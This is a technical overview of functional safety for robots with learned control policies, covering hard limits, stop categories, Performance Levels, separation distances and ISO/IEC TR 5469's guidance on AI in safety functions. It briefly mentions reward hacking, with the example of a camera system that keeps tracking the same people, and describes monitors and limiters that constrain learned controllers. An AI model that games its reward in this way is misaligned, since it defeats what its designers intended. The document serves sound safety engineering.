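# Safety architecture for robots with learned control: hard limits, graceful degradation and functional safety standards

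## Learned policies, safety functions and safe states

Industrial robots have traditionally followed programs that engineers wrote movement by movement, usually behind a fence that kept people out of reach. A growing number of robots now run on learned policies. A learned policy is a controller, usually a neural network, that has learned from data or by trial and error how to turn sensor readings into robot commands. It can handle objects and rooms that no programmer described, but for the same reason nobody can list in advance everything it will do. Engineers therefore build simpler mechanisms around the policy that stop the robot or restrict its motion. The rules for building these mechanisms come from functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective control systems working correctly when needed.

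### Learned policies and the missing specification

In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and training adjusts the network until its commands resemble the recorded ones. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, usually in simulation at first, a numerical reward scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. A vision-language-action model is a larger network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs motion. Developers typically start from a model that already relates images to text and train it further on robot recordings. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that these models have replaced collections of task-specific policies with a single system that drives high-level behaviour.

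None of these methods starts from a statement of what the robot must do in every situation. Demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrators met, and a reward scores only what its author thought to include. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) connects these methods with two familiar failures: imitation that overfits its examples, and reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward without doing what the designer wanted. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the international technical report on functional safety and AI, which India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives an example of reward hacking. A camera system rewarded for detecting people may keep following the same people and miss critical events elsewhere.

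According to the report, machine learning replaces a written specification with a choice of training data, so an inspector cannot trace the robot's behaviour back to an individual requirement. Testing is also harder. The structure of ordinary software partly matches the structure of the problem, so a tester can choose cases that exercise each part of both. Most data-driven models lack that match, and new training data that corrects one fault can change the behaviour that guarded against another.

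A formal specification, by contrast, can be very short. Manganaris and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that must keep returning to two offices, must visit the break room at least once, and must never be in the conference room while the room is busy. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, one can write the last requirement as

$$\Box\,(C_{\text{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C)$$

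which reads: at every moment, if the conference room is busy, the robot is not in it. Nobody has an equally exact formula for "tidy the kitchen". A list of things that must never happen while the robot tidies is much easier to write, and most of the safety architecture for learned control rests on that difference. The formula has a weak spot, though, because it takes for granted that some sensor reports correctly whether the room is busy.

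### One command, from policy to joint

Suppose a vision-language-action model controls an arm beside a worker and is instructed to put a cup on a shelf. The policy takes in camera images and the current joint angles, and outputs a small displacement of the gripper or a short series of target positions. Motion-control software converts that output into joint angles, smooths them into a trajectory and sends it to the motor drives, the power electronics that regulate the current through each motor. The current produces torque, which turns the joint through a gearbox, and an encoder on the joint reports the angle back. These lower-level control loops run much faster than the policy, so one policy command becomes many small corrections at the motors.

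Feng and colleagues divide the same chain into four layers. The top layer is the cloud, which supplies updates and training. Below it are a layer for algorithms and decisions, a layer for the operating system, middleware and drivers, and a physical layer of sensors and actuators, which they call "the last line of defense against physical harm".

A safety controller runs alongside this chain, separately from the main control software. It is a dedicated computer, often a safety PLC (programmable logic controller), with its own connections to emergency-stop buttons, laser scanners and position sensors. It can compare the arm's measured speed and position with fixed limits and signal the motion controller to slow down. It can also block the power that produces torque at the drives, or disconnect the supply and let the brakes close.

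An intervention low in the control chain depends on few other components. Blocking torque works regardless of what the policy and motion software are doing, but it leaves no control over how the arm comes to rest. A correction higher in the chain can let the robot finish its task, but only if everything below executes it correctly.

The *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, lists limits on joint position and speed, on speed and force at the tool, and on momentum, as well as up to eight planes that bound the workspace. Two more limits cap the time and distance the arm needs to stop. If the arm exceeds any of these limits, the safety system stops it. None of them refers to cups, shelves or instructions, so the safety controller can enforce them without a model of the task.

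### Hazards, risks and safe states

The safety vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. Its fourth part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines the terms, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 repeats the main ones. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, so a machine can meet the definition and still occasionally hurt someone.

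Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, criticised this chain of definitions. The first edition of IEC 61508 tied tolerable risk to "the current values of society" without specifying who had to accept the risk. More than 5,000 people a year were then dying on German roads, but because people kept driving, the roads counted as safe under that definition. TR 5469 refers instead to the current state of the art, so someone must still judge what is tolerable, but that judgement falls to engineers rather than society. The objection has some force for robots with learned control. Presses and welding cells have decades of accepted practice behind them, but household robots have almost none, so their designers must choose a level of risk and defend it.

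IEC 61508 also separates the equipment under control, the control system that operates it, and the safety-related systems that keep it safe. Ladkin points out that the control system may or may not count as safety-related. A learned policy belongs to the control system, and its designers usually want to keep it out of the safety-related category because everything in that category must reach a set reliability. The standards grade this reliability by Performance Level (PL) or Safety Integrity Level (SIL) and measure it partly as dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

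A safety function is intended to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it in one, with respect to a specific hazardous event. If the event is a robot arm striking a worker who reaches for a cup, a scanner might detect a person within a set distance and signal the safety controller, which makes the drives stop the arm. The safety function fails if any of these parts fails. It does not protect against a different event, such as the gripper dropping the cup on the worker's foot.

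*Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from ZVEI, the German electrical manufacturers' association, defines a safe state as the state of a unit when safety is achieved. On factory machines, engineers almost always reach it by switching off the energy. ZVEI forbids that method where losing energy itself creates a hazard, such as when a clamp drops a heavy tool. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for American workplace inspectors, mentions a hydraulic arm that drops on a worker when the pressure leaks away. A two-legged robot falls over without power. Designers therefore have to work out the safe state for each robot and each hazard.

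### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping. The last column gives the name of the matching function inside the motor drive.

| Stop category | Motion | Drive power | Drive function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncontrolled: each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its path | Off at once | Safe torque off (STO) |
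| 1 | Controlled: the arm slows down along its path | Off after standstill | Safe stop 1 (SS1) |
| 2 | Controlled | Stays on | Safe stop 2 (SS2) |

Category 0 needs the least working equipment, so it is the natural response to a fault in the safety system. However, Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category*, a page from the robot maker's manual, warns that category 0 stops wear the joint brakes and advises against using them unless unavoidable. After a category 0 or 1 stop, someone must restart the robot. After a category 2 stop, work can resume immediately, but the motors stay powered, so the safety controller must keep checking that the arm is not moving.

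A person starts an emergency stop by pressing a red button. On Universal Robots' arms it is a category 1 stop. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* classes it as a complementary measure and not a safeguard, because it works only if somebody notices the danger in time. A protective stop usually starts automatically, when a person crosses a light curtain or enters the field of a scanner. Universal Robots calls this a safeguard stop and uses category 2 for it, with an automatic or manual restart. The company's *Glossary* also applies "protective stop" to a category 0 stop after a fault, so the term indicates the purpose of a stop more than what happens to the power. By default, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for complete robot applications, requires higher reliability from the protective stop than from the emergency stop, according to a table from the machinery-safety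 company IBF Solutions.

### Failures with nothing broken

In functional safety, failures are either random hardware failures or systematic failures. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time because a component degrades, such as when a relay contact welds shut or a transistor ages. Engineers can measure how often this happens across many identical parts and use the rate in calculations. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a programming error, which engineers can remove only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation. *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (Schäbe, 2025) explains that a systematic failure may still appear at a random moment, because the environment determines when the error takes effect.

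IEC acknowledges in the introduction to its standard's definitions that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. The standard therefore prescribes methods of specification, design and testing to address them. A manufacturer that meets all the requirements may claim the target failure rate for the safety function as a whole.

Now suppose the policy in the cup example mistakes the worker's hand for the cup and closes the gripper on it. The camera, processor, drives and motors all work and nothing has degraded, so this is not a random hardware failure. It fits the definition of a systematic failure better, since the same network with the same input will normally repeat the mistake, and retraining the network to correct it is a change of design. But the methods prescribed for systematic failures fit this case badly, because they compare a program with its specification,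 and this policy may have no specification that the wrong movement violates.

Some engineers still treat such errors as random. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does so for an image detector in an emergency braking system. The detector is deterministic and keeps no memory of earlier images, yet the analysis defines its failure probability as the long-run share of wrong responses to randomly drawn images, and enters it in a fault tree alongside ordinary component failures. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) offers some support for this approach. It notes that the car standard ISO 26262 considers only systematic errors in software, while learned models also have statistical error. By contrast, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring software in general through random failures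 is infeasible and does little to expose the underlying design faults.

A failure rate for a policy is useful, but it may not hold under new conditions. Schäbe, writing only about hardware, warns that a rate measured under one set of conditions applies to another only if the new conditions do not change the underlying probabilities. Relays can often meet that test, but a policy moved to a room with mirrored doors receives different images from those used to measure its failure rate, so the rate may mean very little there. Combining responses is also a problem, because the braking analysis uses a binomial model, which treats responses to successive images as independent. Successive images of one scene are nearly identical, so mistakes will probably come in runs.

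### Separating decisions from limits

Designers who can neither specify a policy completely nor give it a dependable failure rate can still design the robot so that safety does not depend on the policy, by having another part of the system limit what the robot can do. This approach predates learned control. OSHA defines a limiting device as one that restricts the robot's space by stopping all motion, independently of the control program and the application programs. ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies the same reasoning to AI and describes supervision functions that take over when they detect a safety problem. More elaborate versions include the Simplex architecture, which switches the robot to a simpler backup controller, and safety filters, which correct individual commands.

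Separating the safety controller from the learned policy lets assessors concentrate on a scanner, a speed limit and a stop circuit, all of which have specifications. Developers can also retrain the policy without repeating the whole assessment, as long as the new behaviour brings no new hazards. The separation fails if the two parts share a weakness. For example, if the safety controller detects people with the same image network the policy uses, one misidentified hand makes both fail.

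Even with full independence, the limits may not be sufficient. A cap on tool speed softens a blow from the gripper, but it doesn't stop the arm from pouring boiling water over someone at a permitted speed. Safety functions address hazardous events identified in advance, and a policy that can take on new tasks can create others. Feng and colleagues note that an instruction without openly harmful wording may still lead to a dangerous action.

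The other open question is whether the robot remains useful within its limits. An arm that never moves would satisfy every limit on speed and force but do no work. Where ISO 10218-2 calls for reduced speed, the limit is 250 millimetres per second, so a reach of one metre takes at least four seconds. Frequent stops also take time, and ZVEI reports that people repeatedly blame safety equipment for unwanted downtime, which gives them a reason to tamper with it.

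## How functional safety standards turn a hazard into a requirement

A speed limit or protective stop helps only if it works when needed, so designers have to decide how reliable to make it. For machines, they usually follow ISO 13849, using the hazard to determine a required Performance Level and then choosing circuits and components to meet it. IEC 62061, the machinery version of IEC 61508, uses Safety Integrity Levels for the same purpose.

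### From a hazard to a Performance Level

The process begins with ISO 12100, the general standard for machine risk assessment. The designer describes the machine's limits, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then lists the hazards and estimates the risk of each. If a risk is too high, the designer first tries to change the machine itself, for example by choosing a weaker arm, then adds guards and protective devices, and uses warnings and training last. A protective measure that depends on the control system becomes a safety function, and ISO 13849 applies to it.

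The designer then rates the hazard on a risk graph with three parameters. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide by Germany's statutory accident insurers to the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, explains how to choose each value:

- Severity is S1 if the injury normally heals and S2 if it is normally permanent or fatal.
- Exposure is F2 if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or spend more than a twentieth of the operating time there. Otherwise it is F1.
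- Avoidance is P1 if a person can get out of the way under certain conditions, and P2 if that is scarcely possible.

| Severity and exposure | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1, F1 | PL a | PL b |
| S1, F2 | PL b | PL c |
| S2, F1 | PL c | PL d |
| S2, F2 | PL d | PL e |

Suppose the arm that puts cups on a shelf beside a worker is strong enough to crush a hand (S2), and the worker reaches into its space every few minutes (F2). If the arm moves slowly and the worker has room to step back, avoidance is P1 and the protective stop needs PL d. If the arm is fast and the worker stands in a corner, avoidance is P2 and the stop needs PL e.

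The policy's skill does not affect these ratings. According to DGUV, the avoidance rating may depend only on physical means, because a control component could fail. A developer therefore cannot justify choosing P1 by arguing that the policy has learned to steer around hands.

Ordinary control software can affect the required level in one way. Since 2015, the standard has let designers lower that level by one step if the probability of a hazardous event is low, which they can argue from the reliability of the ordinary controller or the accident history of comparable machines. DGUV is cautious about the reliability argument. It questions how to rate components that have good figures but no practical record, and notes that software errors can also cause hazardous events. A new learned policy has neither a dependable failure rate nor a long accident history, so its designers have little basis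 for claiming the reduction. Even a good accident history is limited evidence, because the safety functions on the older machines may have prevented accidents.

Analysts can also apply the graph differently. In *Machine Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) analyses a saw whose blade must stop when someone opens its door. The blade can kill, but the operator can see it and has room to get away, and Lundteigen assigns PL d. Under those conditions, the graph gives PL d only if exposure is frequent (F2). But the first calculation assumes that someone opens the door once a day, which under DGUV's 15-minute rule would normally mean F1 and only PL c.

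### The failure rates behind the levels

Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). DGUV and Lundteigen give the same ranges for the Performance Levels, and Lundteigen adds the matching SILs. The last column converts the upper end of each range into years of continuous operation.

| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | Average time between failures at the upper end |
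|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 1,140 years |

PL d and SIL 2 cover the same range of dangerous failure rates, from one failure in ten million hours to one in a million hours. IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, but the machinery standards do not use it.

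A thousand robots running around the clock, each with one safety function at the weak end of PL d, would have about nine dangerous failures a year between them. A dangerous failure stops the safety function from working, but it injures someone only if a person needs the function before anybody notices the fault. Measuring the failure rate directly would take millions of hours of testing, so engineers calculate it from the design.

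### Circuits and components

ISO 13849 sorts circuits into five categories by how they behave when a part fails. A channel is a chain of parts, from sensor to actuator, that can carry out the safety function on its own.

| Category | Structure | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | PL b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | PL c |
| 2 | One channel with automatic tests | PL d |
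| 3 | Usually two channels, so that a single fault does not disable the function | Usually PL d, sometimes PL e |
| 4 | As category 3, with almost all faults detected in time | PL e |

To determine the level, the designer needs each channel's mean time to dangerous failure (MTTF_D) as well as the category. MTTF_D counts as low from 3 to 10 years, medium from 10 to 30 and high from 30 to 100. It is a statistical average across many parts, so a value of 100 years does not mean that any one part will last that long. The standard's simplified method assumes a service life of 20 years.

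For parts that wear with use, engineers start from B₁₀D, the number of operations after which 10% of a batch have failed dangerously. If n is the number of operations per year,

$$\text{MTTF}_D = \frac{B_{10D}}{0.1 \times n}$$

In a second version of the saw example, Lundteigen assumes that someone opens the door every minute for 16 hours a day, or 350,400 times a year. The gate of a busy robot cell could work in the same way. The door switch has a B₁₀D of 20 million, which gives 571 years. The contactor, a heavy relay that cuts the motor's power, has a B₁₀D of 2 million, which gives 57 years. The failure rates of the two parts add up:

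$$\frac{1}{\text{MTTF}_D} = \frac{1}{571} + \frac{1}{57}, \qquad \text{MTTF}_D \approx 52 \text{ years}$$

The channel's value is high, and the contactor almost entirely determines it.

The remaining figure is diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. Coverage from 60% to 90% counts as low, from 90% to 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high. Lundteigen assumes 60% for the switch and 75% for the contactor, which gives an average of 73.6% weighted by failure rate. Lundteigen calls this medium and accepts a category 2 circuit for PL d. But 73.6% is low according to Lundteigen's own table, and category 2 with low coverage and a high MTTF_D reaches only PL c. A fuller calculation might still reach PL d, since the simplified method is conservative. However, when Lundteigen repeats the example under IEC 62061, the contactor has to be doubled, which suggests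 that the single-contactor design is too weak.

Duplicating a part helps only if the two copies do not fail together. For categories 2, 3 and 4, the designer must score at least 65 out of 100 points on a checklist of measures against such common-cause failures. In an example from DGUV, a single voltage surge in the power supply could disable two standard PLCs in separate channels at the same time.

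Stopping a robot arm involves several drives, and the PFH values of all the parts add up. Suppose a scanner contributes 2 × 10⁻⁷, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁷, and each of six joint drives 1 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 9 × 10⁻⁷, just inside PL d. A seventh joint drive would raise it to 10⁻⁶, and the function would drop to PL c. DGUV advises counting only the drives that endanger the person at a given spot, but on an arm any joint may be able to swing the gripper into someone.

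### What changed for robots in 2025

ISO 10218 applies these methods to industrial robots, and its requirements take precedence over the general standards where they differ. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer sells it, and Part 2 covers the application, which includes the tool, workpieces, task program and surrounding machines. The latest revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

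The 2011 edition generally required PL d or SIL 2 for safety functions on every robot. The new edition divides robots into two classes, according to a clause-by-clause comparison in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). A Class I robot has a manipulator of at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. Its safety functions need only PL b or SIL 1, which permits up to ten times as many dangerous failures as PL d. A robot that exceeds any of these limits, such as a light arm that moves at one metre per second, belongs to Class II and needs PL d or SIL 2. IBF Solutions expects Class II to include the vast majority of industrial robots.

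Part 2 now also sets levels for individual safety functions instead of one level for all. *More safety for humans and machines*, a page from the sensor manufacturer SICK, describes these levels as the outcome of a risk evaluation for each application. Hartmann and colleagues describe a binding table of minimum levels, which would leave less room for disagreements like the one in the saw example. The new edition also defines more safety functions, including limits on stopping time and stopping distance.

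The other large change concerns robots that share space with people. ISO had published the rules for them separately in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066, and has now moved most of them into Part 2. The term "collaborative robot" has gone. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) explains that only an application can be collaborative, because the safety of the arrangement depends on more than the robot. The revised standard describes three methods:

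- In hand-guided control, a person leads the robot by hand.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops before a person can reach it.
- In power and force limiting, contact may happen, but it must stay below set limits of force and pressure.

The contact limits cover 29 body regions and distinguish between impact, where the body part can recoil, and clamping, where it cannot. Hartmann and colleagues report that the annex with the values remains informative, meaning it is guidance, although the main text refers to it and requires force and pressure measurements. The annex with the formula for separation distance is binding.

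### Calculating a separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring has to ensure that the robot is standing still by the time a person reaches it. The minimum distance is

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + d_s + C + Z$$

where v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, T_r is the time the safety system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop, and d_s is the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

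Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that is moving at 1.0 metre per second. The safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then stops in 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres. During those 0.5 seconds the person covers 0.8 metres. The arm covers 0.1 metres before it starts braking and 0.2 metres while braking. The minimum distance is therefore

$$0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 \text{ metres}$$

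plus the allowances C and Z.

Most of this distance comes from the person's walking, so the time the robot takes to stop matters more than how far the arm moves. A sensor that is 0.1 seconds slower adds 0.26 metres. Slowing the arm to 0.5 metres per second, with the same braking force, cuts the stopping time to 0.2 seconds and the total distance to 0.58 metres. A robot can therefore slow down and keep working as someone approaches, instead of stopping as soon as it detects them.

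The result holds only if its assumptions do. If the person runs at 3 metres per second, the distance grows to 1.8 metres, and an arm set for 1.1 metres will still be moving when the person reaches it. A heavy load can also lengthen the stop. For robots without the new stopping limits, Part 1 requires manufacturers to measure stopping times and distances at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach. If a learned policy chooses what to pick up, the designer should use the longest measured stopping time and distance, because nobody knows the load in advance.

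### Keeping the policy outside the safety system

The separation formula, like the fixed limits on speed, force and position, does not refer to the source of the robot's commands, so the safety controller triggers the same stop whether the motion came from a hand-written program, a joystick or a neural network.

As long as the policy stays outside the safety-related parts, the required level applies only to the scanner, the safety controller and the drives. In principle, a robot with a learned policy can therefore conform to ISO 10218 without anyone calculating a failure rate for the policy.

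This depends on keeping ordinary software separate from the safety functions. Ordinary software must not overwrite safety-related values, and safety signals must always have priority. DGUV rules out combining ordinary and safety signals with a logical OR, which could let ordinary software keep a motor running after the safety controller had withdrawn permission. The 2025 edition also requires checks on safety settings, such as checksums that reveal a changed speed limit. If a neural network detects the people, it becomes part of the safety function, a case ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses.

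Open-ended tasks cause more trouble than the policy's position in the control system. Part 2 requires a risk assessment of the whole application, including its workpieces and task program, but a robot that follows spoken instructions may have no fixed list of either. Separation monitoring still works fairly well, since a stopped arm is unlikely to hurt someone with whatever it is holding unless it drops it. Contact limits work badly because the integrator, the company that installs the robot, measures the pressure for a known tool and workpiece. If the robot picks up a screwdriver, the same force may act on a hundredth of the area and produce a hundred times the pressure. The designer then has to restrict what the robot may hold near people or keep the robot away from them.

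### What a conforming robot may still do

A Performance Level describes how rarely a safety function fails, whether or not the limit it enforces is well chosen. A PL d function will enforce a distance of 1.1 metres just as reliably in a corridor where people run and that distance is too short.

The calculated PFH also covers only random hardware failures, not systematic ones. DGUV warns that even the best figures are useless if the designer has overlooked something fundamental or someone uses the product in the wrong environment. A low PFH for the protective stop therefore does not indicate how often the policy will make a movement that requires it. Frequent demands can weaken the protection, because switches and contactors wear with use. In the saw example, increasing door openings from one a day to one a minute cut the channel's MTTF_D from about 50,000 years to 52.

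The standard's scope leaves out many of the places where developers want to use learned policies. ISO limits it to workplaces closed to the public, where the people present are working adults. The European edition of Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes consumer products, healthcare robots and service robots in public places. It covers an arm on a mobile platform but not the hazards of the platform's movement, so it does not cover a humanoid falling over. The draft standard ISO 25785-1 addresses that gap.

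Conformity also has limited legal effect. Under the EU's Machinery Directive, a manufacturer that follows ISO 10218 may presume that its robot meets the corresponding legal requirements, but only within the standard's scope and only while the EU's Official Journal lists the standard. Home use is outside that scope, so a manufacturer that sells the same arm for home kitchens has to demonstrate the arm's safety another way. Part 1 also treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so a conforming arm can still be part of an unsafe application.

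## What the standards say about machine learning

A designer who keeps the learned policy outside the safety functions can apply ISO 13849 and ISO 10218 almost as before. The standards become difficult to apply when a neural network is part of a safety function, for example when it finds people in camera images so that the robot can stop for them. The main guidance on this case is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report. It contains explanations and examples but no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim conformity with it.

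### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies each use of AI on two scales. The usage level describes how closely the AI is connected to a safety function.

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions inside the safety system | A network detects people and triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but makes no decisions for it | A network checks whether a safety camera is dirty |
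| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A language model drafts code for the protective stop |
| B2 | Helps with development, with no automated decisions | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network slows the arm early, so that it needs fewer protective stops |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A policy runs on its own computer, fully segregated from the safety controller |

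The technology class describes how well engineers can check the technology. They can develop and review Class I technology, such as a linear formula whose parameters an engineer has chosen by hand, entirely under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify methods that cover the rest. For Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. One system can include technology from several classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

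At levels A1 to C, existing standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional requirements, and Class III has no known solution. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes. The scheme is only an example, and no numerical threshold separates Class II from Class III.

### Three robots in the scheme

Suppose a vision-language-action model moves an arm, and a separate safety controller stops the arm if it exceeds 250 millimetres per second. The speed limiter contains no AI, so the policy is at level C or D. A large policy with no specification is probably Class III, which means it may run behind the limiter at level D, but the table has no solution for it at level C.

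TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, which is how often the system has to act. A policy that often moves the robot too fast raises this rate. The designer can still argue for level D by assuming that the policy constantly violates the speed limit. If the safety controller checks the speed continuously, and the designer has calculated its failure rate and contactor wear on that assumption, the policy cannot make the limiter less reliable than calculated. The policy must also be unable to change the limit or delay the speed signal.

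A design outside robotics has the same ambiguity. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) uses learned models to forecast how a hydrogen leak will spread while a ship refuels, so that operators have time to act before the gas concentration triggers an emergency shutdown. The paper places the models at level D because the shutdown runs independently on a conventional safety controller. But the forecast is meant to lower the demand rate by making shutdowns rarer, so the example in TR 5469 points to level C.

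A neural network that detects people for a protective stop is at level A1. TR 5469 describes a similar case, a driverless vehicle that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras send images to a network, which estimates the distance to each point in view. Conventional software turns these distances into a 3D scene, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, stops the motor. The network doesn't have to recognise a person or decide whether to stop, and testers can compare its estimates with measured distances.

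TR 5469 puts this network in Class II, on the grounds that methods exist for each property it needs. But the published analysis is thin. For example, it lists test plans and "predetermined stopping criteria" for deciding when verification is complete, but gives no values for those criteria.

A policy that changes its own parameters in service has to be at level D in the table, because levels A1 to C require learning to end before the robot goes into use. This requirement does not apply when the manufacturer retrains the policy at headquarters and sends out a tested update, because each version stays fixed between updates.

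### Bans and obstacles in the existing standards

According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it, though the report does not name them. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard, comes close to a ban. Its table of software architecture techniques marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. That entry is about AI that corrects faults in a running system and does not mention networks that detect people.

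The rest of IEC 61508-3 is a bigger obstacle because it prescribes techniques for programs that people write line by line. An annex to TR 5469 reviews these techniques and concludes that most suit the software around a network, such as compilers and mathematical libraries. Several, including coding rules and restrictions on the programming language, are very difficult to apply to the trained model.

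TR 5469 also lists five problems with verifying learned models, and each undermines a routine practice in safety software:

- **No prior specification.** Before engineers can trace a requirement to code and tests, they have to know what it means, and for a learned model that may be unclear. "Detect all pedestrians" sounds complete until someone asks whether it covers a person in a wheelchair. Sensor standards such as IEC 61496 help by breaking detection into smaller functions, for example that a certain number of pixels must return a value within a set tolerance. Engineers can trace those functions whether or not the software learned them.
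- **Behaviour that cannot be separated.** Conventional software usually has a separate countermeasure for each hazard, which engineers can test on its own. After retraining a network on images of crouching workers, they have to test standing workers again as well.
- **Limited test coverage.** Testers normally record which statements and branches of a program their tests have run, and aim for 100%. Deep networks typically have no branching statements, so a single camera image can run almost all the code. Full coverage then reveals very little about which images the network gets wrong.
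- **Unpredictability.** Testers often group inputs that a program should treat alike and try a few from each group. A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, but a change too small for a person to see can alter its answer completely. A correct result for one photograph of a worker is therefore weak evidence about the next.
- **Drift.** Engineers validate a conventional safety function before release and then leave it unchanged. An unchanged network can become wrong because its surroundings change. TR 5469 describes a model that judges the minimum safe distance to an operator from sensor readings. If someone speeds up the machine, the same readings call for a larger distance, but the model still gives the old one.

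TR 5469 proposes that the test data include every hazardous scenario in the hazard analysis and all reasonable variations of each. For a protective stop, the variations might include posture, clothing, lighting and partly hidden bodies. Testers check that each variation has enough diverse examples and that the results stay stable under small changes. This method depends on someone having thought of the scenario. If the hazard analysis leaves out a worker carrying a large mirror, the test data probably will too.

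### Backup, supervision and voting

Because testing cannot show that a model is safe, TR 5469 recommends building a system that tolerates the model's failures instead of relying only on a better model. It describes three architectures for doing this.

In a backup architecture, a monitor switches from the AI to a conventional controller, or turns off the power, when it detects a problem. It may check the inputs for images unlike the training data, the outputs for forbidden values, or signals inside the network. When the input is a whole image, though, simple limits on it are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data. Confidence scores from inside the network can be misleading because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. A monitor of the outputs has to act while the backup can still reach a safe state. If it waits until a robot arm is a centimetre from a worker, the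 arm's momentum will carry it into them.

Supervision leaves the AI in control but restricts its outputs to a safe range. TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too simple and tight, the AI ends up imitating the limiter, which wastes its skill. Fixed limits on commands also work poorly for moving machines, because whether a command is safe depends on the robot's current position and speed, and the robot takes time to respond. For such machines, TR 5469 refers to barrier functions, a mathematical method for computing limits that vary with the robot's state.

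In a voting architecture, several models process the same situation and the system combines their answers. Suppose three networks each miss a person in one image out of 1,000, and the system follows the majority. If their errors are independent, at least two of them miss the same person with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-6}, \qquad p = 10^{-3}$$

which is more than 300 times better than one network. If all three learned from the same pictures and fail on the same people, the probability is still one in 1,000. To make shared errors less likely, TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. But it also reports that images designed to fool one network often fool others with a different structure.

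According to TR 5469, any one of these architectures can be sufficient, and designers may combine them. This seems to overrate voting. A conventional backup or limiter can keep a robot safe even when its designers don't understand the network's errors, provided the monitor or limit is sound. Voting improves safety only to the extent that the networks' errors differ, and designers have to show that they do for networks they could not fully verify individually.

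Flehmig and colleagues adapt these patterns for the hydrogen system. One component checks the incoming data, another monitors the AI, and a human operator can override its output. They leave out the automatic backup because the emergency shutdown does not depend on the AI. However, a human supervisor does not always make a system safer. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't notice black ice, doesn't understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

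### New editions and missing requirements

A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Voting on Part 1, the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026. Under a draft of that part, the standard applies to Class I software without further conditions, and to Class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not apply to Class III software, although designers may still use SILs for the hardware that runs it.

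The 2025 voting draft of Part 3, the software part, covers AI only by referring to outside guidance. It has a new annex on "data driven systems", but the annex's headings are about configurable parameters, not training. The new edition therefore recognises AI in the general standard but leaves the method to TS 22440.

TS 22440 is a technical specification, so unlike TR 5469 it will contain requirements. It covers the same uses of AI and also considers how security threats can affect safety. According to BSI, the British standards body, the project is needed because the general functional safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes it hard for industry to adopt AI.

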